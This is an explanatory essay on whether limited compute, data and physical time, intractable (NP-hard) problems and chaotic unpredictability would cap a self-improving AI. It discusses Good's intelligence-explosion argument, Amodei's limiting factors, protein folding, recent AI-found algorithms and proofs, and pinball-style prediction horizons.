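# Would finite resources and intractable problems limit a self-improving AI?

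## What self-improvement is and what could limit it

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. If each round of progress comes faster than the one before, the process becomes an intelligence explosion. People have argued for decades about whether that would happen. Some skeptics accept that machines may come to design machines, but argue that progress requires more than intelligence. Some problems take more calculation than any computer can do, some forecasts need measurements that nobody can make, and chips, electricity and laboratory time are scarce.

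The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he published it, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

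1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than people are.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than the one people designed, which is to say better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, so the same thing happens again, and keeps happening.
5. Machine intelligence runs away and leaves human intelligence far behind.

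Good inferred an intelligence explosion from a machine that can design better machines, but supported the step only with the word "unquestionably". Whether repeated redesign leads to an explosion depends on how much each redesign adds and how much work it takes. Suppose every machine designs a successor 50 per cent more capable than itself. After ten generations, capability is about 58 times its starting level. Now suppose the first redesign adds 50 per cent, the next 25, the next 12.5, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, yet capability never reaches 2.4 times its starting level. Or suppose the gains stay at 50 per cent but each redesign takes twice as much work as the last. If the first takes a year and the designers never get any faster, ten redesigns take 1,023 years.

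All three stories are consistent with everything Good assumed. For an explosion, he also needed each designer to be able to build a better one, with the effort and resources required growing no faster than the designers improve. Critics attack this step.

Good thought the designers of the first ultraintelligent machine would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and much of his paper concerns a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning and memory. He named no requirement besides intelligence for that machine's successors.

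The modern version replaces Good's single machine with a company's research programme. As Reed (2026) summarises it in *The Goodhart Singularity*, each generation of models will be better at building its successor than the last, so fully automating AI research could quickly produce exponential growth in capabilities. Reed calls this almost the default story of AI progress, but disputes it.

A second weakness in Good's argument is the assumption that "designing machines" is one skill. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, without the papers themselves. The human researchers then graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at deciding what evidence would settle a question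 and at noticing that an approach had failed. This result concerns current systems, while Good's argument starts from a machine that by definition beats people at every part of the work. But it does suggest that a system could write most of a laboratory's code and still fall short of that definition.

### Compute, efficiency and returns

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in arithmetic operations. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If one method needs 10²⁵ operations to reach some level and a later method needs 10²⁴, efficiency has risen tenfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so ten times the chips and ten times the efficiency give a hundred times the effective compute.

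Better algorithms and more chips matter separately because an AI can look for better algorithms on the machines it already has, while more chips have to be manufactured. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms alone, with a fixed stock of chips.

Returns diminish when each further improvement takes more effort than the one before. The forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* gives the example of sorting algorithms, which improved greatly between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959 but only slightly with later methods such as Timsort in 2002. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, applies the same idea to AI as a whole. It estimates that the human range of IQ, about 90 points from very low to very high, corresponds to close to a hundredfold difference in effective training compute, so every 45 points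 takes ten times as much compute as the 45 before. An IQ of 3,000, which people on the forum had suggested, would then take something like 10⁶⁴ times the compute of an average mind. The post suggests that this may be out of reach even for a civilisation using all of its star's energy. The figure is unreliable, because IQ ranks people against other people and nobody has the data to extend it far past the human range.

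Elasticity measures returns as the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. If one per cent more research effort yields half a per cent more progress, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 throughout, a hundredfold increase in effort yields ten times the progress.

### The objection in premises

With those terms the objection can take the form of an explicit argument.

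1. Useful gains, whether in AI research or in the wider world, require solving hard problems and forecasting how the world will behave.
2. Both take data, energy and compute as well as intelligence.
3. Those inputs are finite or slow to grow, and intelligence cannot fully replace them.
4. So an AI that improves itself will run short of something else, and from then on more intelligence will bring little.

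The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an earlier version of this argument against what he called "thinkism", the belief that thinking by itself produces progress. *Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly, called it absurd that a ten-million-fold speed-up in thought would have a negligible effect on innovation. Both points can be true. If a project takes nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for cells to grow, speeding up the thinking ten million times still leaves the three months of waiting. The project would finish about four times as fast, which is a significant gain but far smaller than the speed-up in thought.

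*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* applies the objection to five inputs: compute, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world. It compares AI growth to a colony of bacteria, which grows exponentially until it reaches the edge of the dish. The essay argues that any one constraint is enough to stop exponential growth, so forecasting such growth amounts to claiming that there are no constraints. It concludes that AI will probably stop improving at about the level of a very intelligent human who can hold all of human knowledge in mind.

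The essay's conclusion is much stronger than its reasoning, which establishes that growth must stop somewhere but not how far it can go first. A commenter on the essay accepted that growth would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. The commenter argued that human brains are limited because neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, far slower than a computer's circuits switch, and because a human head has to fit through a birth canal. The essay's author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, conceded that the section on algorithms was the weakest and relied instead on the slow growth of knowledge and the unpredictability of the world.

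The first premise also conflates improving an AI with using its abilities. Better training methods do not obviously depend on forecasting elections or the weather. Those forecasts matter when an AI uses its abilities, and failing at them does not prevent it from improving itself.

### Ceiling, speed and payoff

Few proponents of an intelligence explosion expect AI to become infinitely intelligent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio cites as an influential believer in fast progress, makes a drastic but finite forecast that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Nearly everyone in the dispute already agrees that some ceiling exists, so showing that there is one does not settle the dispute.

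Where the ceiling is matters much more. On the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, a quantity that can grow at most tenfold reaches half its limit after about three of its initial doubling times. If it can grow a thousandfold, it takes about ten doubling times, and if a millionfold, about twenty. Until the quantity gets fairly close to its limit, it grows almost as if there were no limit.

A limit may bound any of three things, and arguments on this subject often slide from one to another.

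The *ceiling* is the highest capability that anyone or anything can reach. A careful child already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a genius can do no better than draw against that child. The *speed* is the rate of getting there. Even a master baker has to wait for the dough to rise. The *payoff* is the real-world advantage that capability brings. A brilliant mathematician picks winning lottery numbers no more often than anyone else does, because the numbers are random.

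AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* also uses noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), as an example of a task so easy that there is no headroom above human performance. It contrasts this with tasks that have a "low ceiling", meaning that even a superintelligence would be bad at them, and looks for such tasks among chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow exponentially. A reader in the LessWrong discussion complained that the piece merged two claims, since one can believe, as this reader did, that a superintelligence would not know everything and that there is still ample headroom above humans. The complaint seems right. A low ceiling on one task limits the payoff of intelligence at that task, but tells us very little about how capable a system can become at other tasks, including designing AI.

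In 2017, the company DeepMind revealed AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without any human examples. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* recounts that it trained for less than 24 hours, on many processors at once, and then decisively beat Stockfish, the reigning computer champion. Human skill was not a ceiling, though the essay puts the case under the heading "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

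### Two lists of limits

The best-known list of limits comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and expects AI to change the world very quickly. Amodei imagined what he called a country of geniuses in a datacenter, made up of millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejected both the idea that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little.

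He proposed replacing both with a question about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a bit more intelligence helps with a given task when everything else stays the same. He compared this to an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once the planes run out, hiring more pilots hardly increases the number of sorties flown. Economists call such inputs complements, because more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

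Amodei named five factors that could be limiting, as the planes are in the example. The right-hand column below, which is not from Amodei, sorts them by what they mainly limit.

| Factor | Amodei's examples | Mainly bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must follow one another | Speed |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them | Speed, while someone can still collect the data |
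| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity, which is chaotic | Payoff |
| Constraints from humans | Rules on clinical trials; public resistance to nuclear power | Speed and payoff |
| Physical laws | The speed of light; the minimum energy needed to erase one bit | Ceiling |

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight went over similar ground in a 2025 essay on the limits of being smart. On the discussion site Hacker News the reader skmurphy set out the five barriers with which it ends:

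- Many problems require new fundamental knowledge, based on new physical measurements and experiments.
- Many require situational knowledge, to create and maintain complex infrastructure.
- Somebody has to move molecules around.
- Feedback loops.
- Chaos and complexity make many phenomena hard to simulate.

Both lists include experiments, the slowness of physical work and chaos. Dynomight's also includes situational knowledge, such as what an engineer knows about a particular power station and may never have written down. Amodei's also includes law, habit, politics and the hard limits of physics. Only the limits of physics are clearly a ceiling on capability, and that ceiling may be very high.

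Several of the other limiting factors also loosen with time. Amodei argues that these factors severely limit intelligence in the short run, but that intelligence gets around them in the long run. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now need live animals to learn, or build the bigger accelerator that physicists lack. He offers the gene-editing technique CRISPR as evidence that ingenuity is often what is scarce. Biologists had known of the underlying bacterial immune mechanism since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes in general. He guesses that having more talented researchers could make discoveries this important at least ten times as frequent. CRISPR is a good example, but it comes from a list of successes, which leaves out ideas that stalled for lack of data.

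In a footnote, Amodei applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. He wrote that powerful AI will probably help create still more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than one might imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease. In the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critic objected that the essay seems to assume AI will stay for five to ten years at a million systems a bit smarter than the smartest humans and perhaps a hundred times faster, without any argument that progress would stop there. The footnote is a weak answer to this objection because Amodei doesn't specify how fast returns fall, and the arithmetic of Good's argument gives 2.4 or 58 depending on that rate.

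## Problems whose cost grows faster than computing power

For some problems, computer scientists can work out how fast the returns to intelligence fall by counting the steps a method takes and seeing how that number grows with the size of the problem. Sometimes it grows so fast that all the computers on Earth together could handle cases only a little larger than one laptop can. Several skeptics have concluded that a superintelligence would face the same limits as everyone else and gain little from being smarter.

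### How costs grow

The size of a problem, n, might be the number of items in a list or stops on a delivery route. Comparing every item in a list with every other takes about n² steps, so a list ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Trying every selection from n items takes 2ⁿ steps, because each item is either in or out, so adding one item doubles the work.

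Extra computing power buys very different amounts of progress in the three cases.

| Cost | Largest solvable case with a million times the compute | With a trillion times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
| n³ | 100 times larger | 10,000 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | about 20 items more | about 40 items more |

The figure is 20 because doubling something 20 times multiplies it by just over a million. Somebody who could handle 40 items before can now handle 60.

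Computer scientists classify problems by this kind of growth. P contains the problems that some method can solve in at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A large sudoku is an example, since a completed grid is easy to check but can be very hard to find. Every problem in P is also in NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

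The best-known NP-hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, and a computer that tries a billion a second needs about two years to try them all. With 25 cities, it needs about ten million years. Another NP-hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT, which is to decide whether a long list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all hold at once.

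Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, or equivalently that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. The belief concerns only methods that solve every case exactly, including the hardest case of each size.

### Systems that have to run their course

The physicist Stephen Wolfram described a related obstacle in the 1980s and called it computational irreducibility. Many processes have a shortcut. For example, a banker can use a formula to find the balance of a savings account after 1,000 years at a fixed interest rate without calculating the balance for each year in between. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to carry out all million steps.

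The usual example is Rule 30, a recipe for colouring rows of cells black or white. Each cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if the upper-left cell is black and the other two are white, or if the upper-left cell is white and at least one of the others is black. A pattern that starts from a single black cell soon looks random. According to *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, a technical note, nobody knows how to predict the pattern's detailed state without computing the rows one by one. An AI would have to do the same or accept an imperfect prediction.

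This limit is real but narrow. According to the note, irreducibility is typically hard to prove, so "no shortcut" usually means that nobody has found one. A computer can also carry out the steps many millions of times faster than a person with squared paper, so it can predict much further ahead. And some questions about an irreducible process are easy to answer. For example, every row of Rule 30 begins and ends with a black cell at a known position, so anybody can locate those two cells in row one million without computing the rest.

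The note suggests that AI research may itself be irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it will produce is to do it. If so, forecasters could not predict its results, but this would not hinder the researchers, human or artificial, because they are carrying out the steps anyway.

### The argument in eight steps

The writer Ramez Naam has used growth rates to argue that no AI will shoot past humanity in the blink of an eye, and he applied them to the design of AI as well. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that some mathematical problems will always challenge computers, so people who work on them "need never fear for lack of work". Neither set out every step. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, filled in the gaps before attacking the result:

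1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Nobody can solve such a task except when it is small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference in the long run.
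7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. So the arrival of intelligent machines will change little.

Gwern thinks the argument is valid but that each of premises 1 to 5 is questionable or false. Complexity theory is relevant to the first three, while premises 4 and 5 are about the value of a small advantage.

Myhrvold's own examples weaken the argument. He mentioned that machines already played chess and Go better than people, but Gwern points out that these games are hard in just the way that was supposed to keep mathematics out of reach. Deciding who can win from a given position in Go, on boards of any size, may be even harder than the problems in NP, yet machines beat people without solving the game.

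### Typical cases and good-enough answers

A problem can be NP-hard even if most instances of it are easy, and the hardest instances seldom arise in practice. In the travelling-salesman problem, for example, real towns cluster along roads and coasts, so a program can rule out enormous numbers of bad tours at once. Researchers have found an exact solution for 85,900 cities. For SAT, Gwern cites a 2012 planning program that solved an instance with 19.9 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, without having to undo a single choice. These results are hard to reconcile with premise 2.

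Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, who write the blog Computational Complexity, have seen better tools change how their subject is taught. A famous cartoon in a 1979 textbook shows an employee telling his boss that he can't find a fast method, but neither can a long line of famous people. Students used to treat a hardness result like this as a reason to give up. The blog's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) describes it as a starting point for trying other approaches, since modern tools often solve or approximate practical cases well.

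In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved an even broader theorem, which some people have used to argue against AI. Under this "no free lunch" theorem, all methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. This doesn't make cleverness worthless, because almost all of those problems are patternless noise. In the problems people actually have, nearby points tend to have similar values and big things are made of smaller ones, and *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* notes that a method that exploits such structure can easily beat one that doesn't.

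When an exact answer is infeasible to compute, an approximate one is usually good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. On a journey of 40,000 kilometres, that is at most about 19 extra kilometres. Few travellers would notice the difference, but eliminating it could take an enormous amount of computing.

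This reply also has limits, which AI recently helped to establish. The Unique Games Conjecture was the claim that a certain puzzle is NP-hard even to approximate. Its proof was among the results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that he had expected to wait another 10 to 20 years for it. One consequence concerns splitting a network into two parts so as to cut as many links as possible. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 88 per cent of the best possible cut, and the proof implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. So if P and NP differ, there are problems for which no amount of intelligence will produce a better guarantee. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and in practice programs often do better than 88 per cent.

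Accepting a small chance of error can also help. If a randomised method misses the answer at most half the time, the chance that 100 independent runs all miss it is below one in 10³⁰, which is smaller than the chance of a hardware error.

The easiest way around a hard problem is often to replace it. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow barcodes on the floor. When America's National Security Agency wanted to read encrypted messages, it put bugs in hardware, stole keys and planted a weakness in a published standard, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked. None of this required a fast way to factor large numbers. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* applies the point to AI, arguing that an NP-hardness result doesn't stop anyone from exploiting a quirk of the case at hand or avoiding the problem entirely. A commenter called the growing number of combinations a "soft limit",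 because even a clever search must eventually come down to trying things. The author replied that people design engines and computer chips without trying every possible design, while evolution, whose search is much blinder, produced neither in billions of years.

Premise 1 is therefore false as stated. The exact, worst-case version of many tasks is NP-hard, but agents rarely need to solve that version. Cryptography is the main exception, because cryptographers look for problems whose typical cases are hard and then pick a case at random.

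### Better methods or more hardware

Premise 3, that the best agent will solve only slightly larger cases, is more robust. If two agents use the same exact method and the computation it needs doubles with each item, the agent with a million times the computing power can handle only 20 more items. Gwern replies that complexity classes leave out constant factors, such as chip speed and code quality. Better engineering can improve these by several orders of magnitude, and a powerful agent can acquire more machines. Gwern adds that an agent that handles inputs two or ten times as large is more than "slightly" better. This reply holds when the computation needed for n items grows like n² or n³, but it fails under exponential growth, because going from 40 items to 80 takes a trillion times the computation.

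The stronger reply is that agents need not use the same method. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, denies that this helps much. He argues in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that if P and NP are different, some classes of problems will always be only approximately solvable, and better solutions will come from more hardware, "not higher intelligence".

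The travelling salesman problem is a good test of this claim. Trying every tour of 25 cities would take about ten million years at a billion tours a second. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that stores the best way of covering each subset of cities and builds longer routes from shorter ones. It takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps, which for 25 cities is 21 seconds at a billion steps a second. The method still takes exponential time, so it does not show that P equals NP, and 50 cities would take about 90 years. But for 25 cities, getting the same speedup from hardware alone would require a computer about 15 trillion times faster.

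Yampolskiy's claim becomes true once someone finds the best possible method, because only hardware can then bring further gains. For most problems, nobody knows how far off that is.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that if P and NP are different, that limits every ordinary computer and plausibly the human brain as well. To outdo humanity, machines would not need a fast way of solving every NP problem. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, where a heuristic is a rule of thumb that works often enough to be useful. On this view, machines and people face the same limit on exact solutions, but how far people are from that limit remains an open question.

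Improving an AI is one example. Finding the best possible settings for a neural network is one of the intractable problems on Gwern's list, so every current AI model uses an approximate solution. The people who train networks start from random settings, make millions of small adjustments that each reduce the error a little, and stop when the result is good enough.

Yampolskiy also argues that a self-improving system must test whether its redesigned code is better, but by Rice's theorem no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being very intelligent. He acknowledges that this difficulty concerns arbitrary programs and doesn't apply in the same way to programs designed for a purpose. In practice, developers test a new model on thousands of tasks and count its successes. The results may mislead them, but this testing doesn't require solving an undecidable problem.

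### Protein folding

Naam gave chemistry as an example of a problem that resists computing power. He wrote that computational chemistry was still hard, even though computing power per dollar had increased trillions-fold since the field began in the 1950s. He added that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, too many for any computer to search.

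In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. DeepMind trained the program on shapes that experimenters had measured over several decades, and it makes its predictions without going through every possible shape. It also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together as the protein evolves.

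Simplified versions of the folding problem are NP-hard, so any fast method would probably fail on some conceivable chains. But proteins in living cells have to fold in a reasonable time, and evolution eliminates chains that can't. The proteins biologists care about are therefore an unusually easy sample of the possible ones. AlphaFold 2 learned the regularities of that sample, so its success is consistent with the hardness results.

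*Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* also lists protein folding among the plausibly irreducible systems. How the chain moves from moment to moment may be irreducible, but AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without simulating those movements. It is much less useful for proteins that have no fixed shape, and much of the rest of chemistry remains as hard as it was when Naam wrote. Still, he chose protein folding as an example because he thought its exponential difficulty would prevent a solution, and for most practical purposes it did not.

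### Faster algorithms and proven floors

In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published an algorithm that means a skeptic can no longer say AI has only got better at coping with hard problems and has not changed how hard they are.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. Researchers failed for so long to lower either exponent that they adopted the hypotheses that neither could be lowered, and used these to argue that many other problems must be hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from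 3 to 2.9995.

Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm. An employee had asked an internal version to check and improve some cryptographic schemes that rely on a related problem being hard to solve. Claude instead found a way to solve that problem faster, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (fragments of words) with no human input. The two authors then simplified and extended the result.

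The algorithm builds on earlier work that converted both 3SUM and shortest paths into the task of multiplying two long, thin grids of numbers, where only a small share of the entries in the product matter. Researchers had made these conversions to show that this task must be hard. Fast multiplication methods repeatedly break the grids into blocks, which produces a branching tree of smaller multiplications. Claude's algorithm follows only the branches that lead to a needed entry. Because this makes the multiplication fast, the earlier conversions now give fast algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and dozens of other problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities and failed.

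The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, n¹·⁹⁹⁹² is about 1.6 per cent smaller than n². To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even the 1.6 per cent is illusory, because it leaves out constant factors that the authors call "enormous". They expect better exponents. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released the same week, though he was sure that some of the ideas would eventually have practical value.

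The new algorithm also doesn't speed up problems whose best known algorithms take exponential time. For general SAT with n variables, brute force takes about 2ⁿ steps, and no known method takes even 1.99999ⁿ. 3SUM and shortest paths were already solvable in polynomial time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams give technical reasons to think that SAT is a different kind of problem and would need different techniques.

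AI has proved limits on how fast algorithms can be, as well as finding faster ones. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n³ steps. After Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, mathematicians wondered how low the exponent could go, and many were confident that the answer was 2. Before October 2026, the best known exponent was just under 2.372. OpenAI's models first lowered it to 2.25 and then, in November, proved that it can go no lower. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the lower bound more shocking than the faster algorithm because he had never expected the bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

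This lower limit matters somewhat for self-improvement, because running and training neural networks consists largely of multiplying grids of numbers. The limit still leaves room for a large speedup in theory, since n³ is a thousand times n²·²⁵ for grids 10,000 wide. Constant factors will probably keep engineers from achieving most of that speedup, but the proof doesn't prevent them from designing networks that need fewer multiplications.

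Gwern mentions quantum computers as one way around such problems, but AI has helped show that this option is limited too. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports the proof of a conjecture that Aaronson made with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The result rules out very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data. Most experts had doubted that such speed-ups existed, and the result doesn't affect speed-ups that exploit a problem's structure.

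### Codes that rely on hard problems

Cryptographic systems rely on the assumption that some problem is hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The number of steps needed to find the grid point closest to a given position seems to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Nobody has proved that lattice problems are that hard, so a much faster method may exist. Even a quasi-polynomial method, which is slower than polynomial but faster than exponential, would make these problems much easier. At n = 1,024, a typical quasi-polynomial method takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for a fully exponential one.

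Claude's work on 3SUM began with a bet of this kind. The cryptographic schemes Claude was supposed to check rely on the difficulty of a search through a network of n points with a number on every link. The task is to find k points that are all linked to one another and whose links add up to zero, and researchers usually assumed that this takes about nᵏ steps. For groups of three points, Alman and Vassilevska Williams lower the exponent from 3 to 2.9983, which refutes the assumption but saves far too few steps to help a codebreaker.

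A greater intelligence can discover that a problem is easier than people thought, but nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easier. Some codes may be secure against any intelligence. *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that some are, but says this probably wouldn't matter much, since a superintelligence could attack the owner of the secret instead.

### Finding proofs

Gwern's list of hard tasks also includes theorem proving. A computer can quickly check a fully detailed proof line by line. But deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-hard, and with no limit on length, no program can do it for every statement. Mathematicians have always worked on cases of this intractable problem, and recently AI has too.

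The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. The proof has about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. With only two choices per line, the number of possible proofs would have more than five million digits. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and confirmed its steps a day after the announcement. Finding the proof took insight, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial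 suggestion late on.

Such searches can still take a lot of computation. For its September proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of agent time, which is a lot for one theorem but a tiny fraction of what an exhaustive search would take. These successes don't show that a machine could prove every true statement, because people mostly hear about the problems that were solved. They do show that the intractability of proof search was a poor guide to which theorems a machine could prove.

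No one has yet solved P versus NP, partly because whole families of techniques provably cannot settle it. If every computer could get instant answers to some fixed set of questions, P and NP would be equal for some sets and different for others. An argument that works no matter which set is chosen therefore can't settle the problem.

The closest result so far is a proof about arithmetic. To calculate the permanent of a grid of numbers, you pick one entry from each row and column, multiply the entries together, and add up the products for every possible way of picking. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the products, which let a computer calculate it in about n³ steps for an n-by-n grid. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my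 kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the conjecture on 23 November, and explains that theorists had long regarded it as a "warmup" for P versus NP. The proofs show that the number of steps needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. They don't show that it grows exponentially, although the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to P versus NP. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026 discussed the Riemann hypothesis and the fluid-flow problem but announced nothing about P versus NP, so the question still appears to be open. Nearly everyone assumes that the two classes differ, so a proof that they are equal would be astonishing, but it might not be of any use. If the fast method took n¹⁰⁰ steps, a problem with ten items would need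 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

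## How far ahead chaotic systems can be predicted

Extra computing power helps at least a little with an intractable problem. But a forecast of a chaotic system can fail even when the calculation is easy, because nobody knows the starting state exactly and any error in the estimate grows exponentially.

### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error δ₀, and errors grow at a rate λ. After a time t the error is δ₀e^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable size Δ, and solving for the time at which that happens gives

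T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

If Δ is as large as the system's normal variation, T is the prediction horizon, after which the forecast is no more accurate than guessing the long-run average.

Better instruments make δ₀ smaller, but the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically as δ₀ shrinks. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times finer than the tolerable error give about ten days of useful forecasts, and measurements a million times finer give about 20. The growth rate λ is a property of the system, so more thinking can't lower it without a change to the system itself.

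Errors grow at very different rates in different chaotic systems. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the characteristic time for errors to grow at less than a second in networks of neurons, and at probably more than 100,000 years in the slow churning of rock beneath the Earth's crust. That churning may well be chaotic, but people can still forecast it over a human lifetime. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because nobody can measure what is happening inside a fault.

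### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, relied mainly on chaos to argue that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. The group's worked example is a simplified game of pinball in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres and is at least L = 5 centimetres from the others.

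The ball usually hits a disk slightly off-centre. If it hits a small distance db further off-centre, the surface there is tilted by an extra angle of at least db/R. The bounce doubles this difference in angle, and the ball then travels at least a distance L to the next disk, where the two possible paths are at least 2L/R × db apart. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

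A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can therefore predict about three bounces before the error exceeds the radius of a disk. A superintelligence that could place it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres), would still have an error of 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, because twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million. The extra precision extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

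AI Impacts argues that nobody can do better than this even in principle, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, locating the ball more precisely than an atom's width would make its velocity uncertain. This overstates the quantum limit. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would limit precision long before that. But even at 10⁻¹⁷ metres, the ball's path could be predicted for only about 22 bounces, so the argument's error of seven orders of magnitude hardly affects its conclusion.

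In this example, an AI could predict at most 12 bounces, compared with three for a human. This limit is not far above human skill, and more computing power cannot raise it.

### Lorenz's stronger limit

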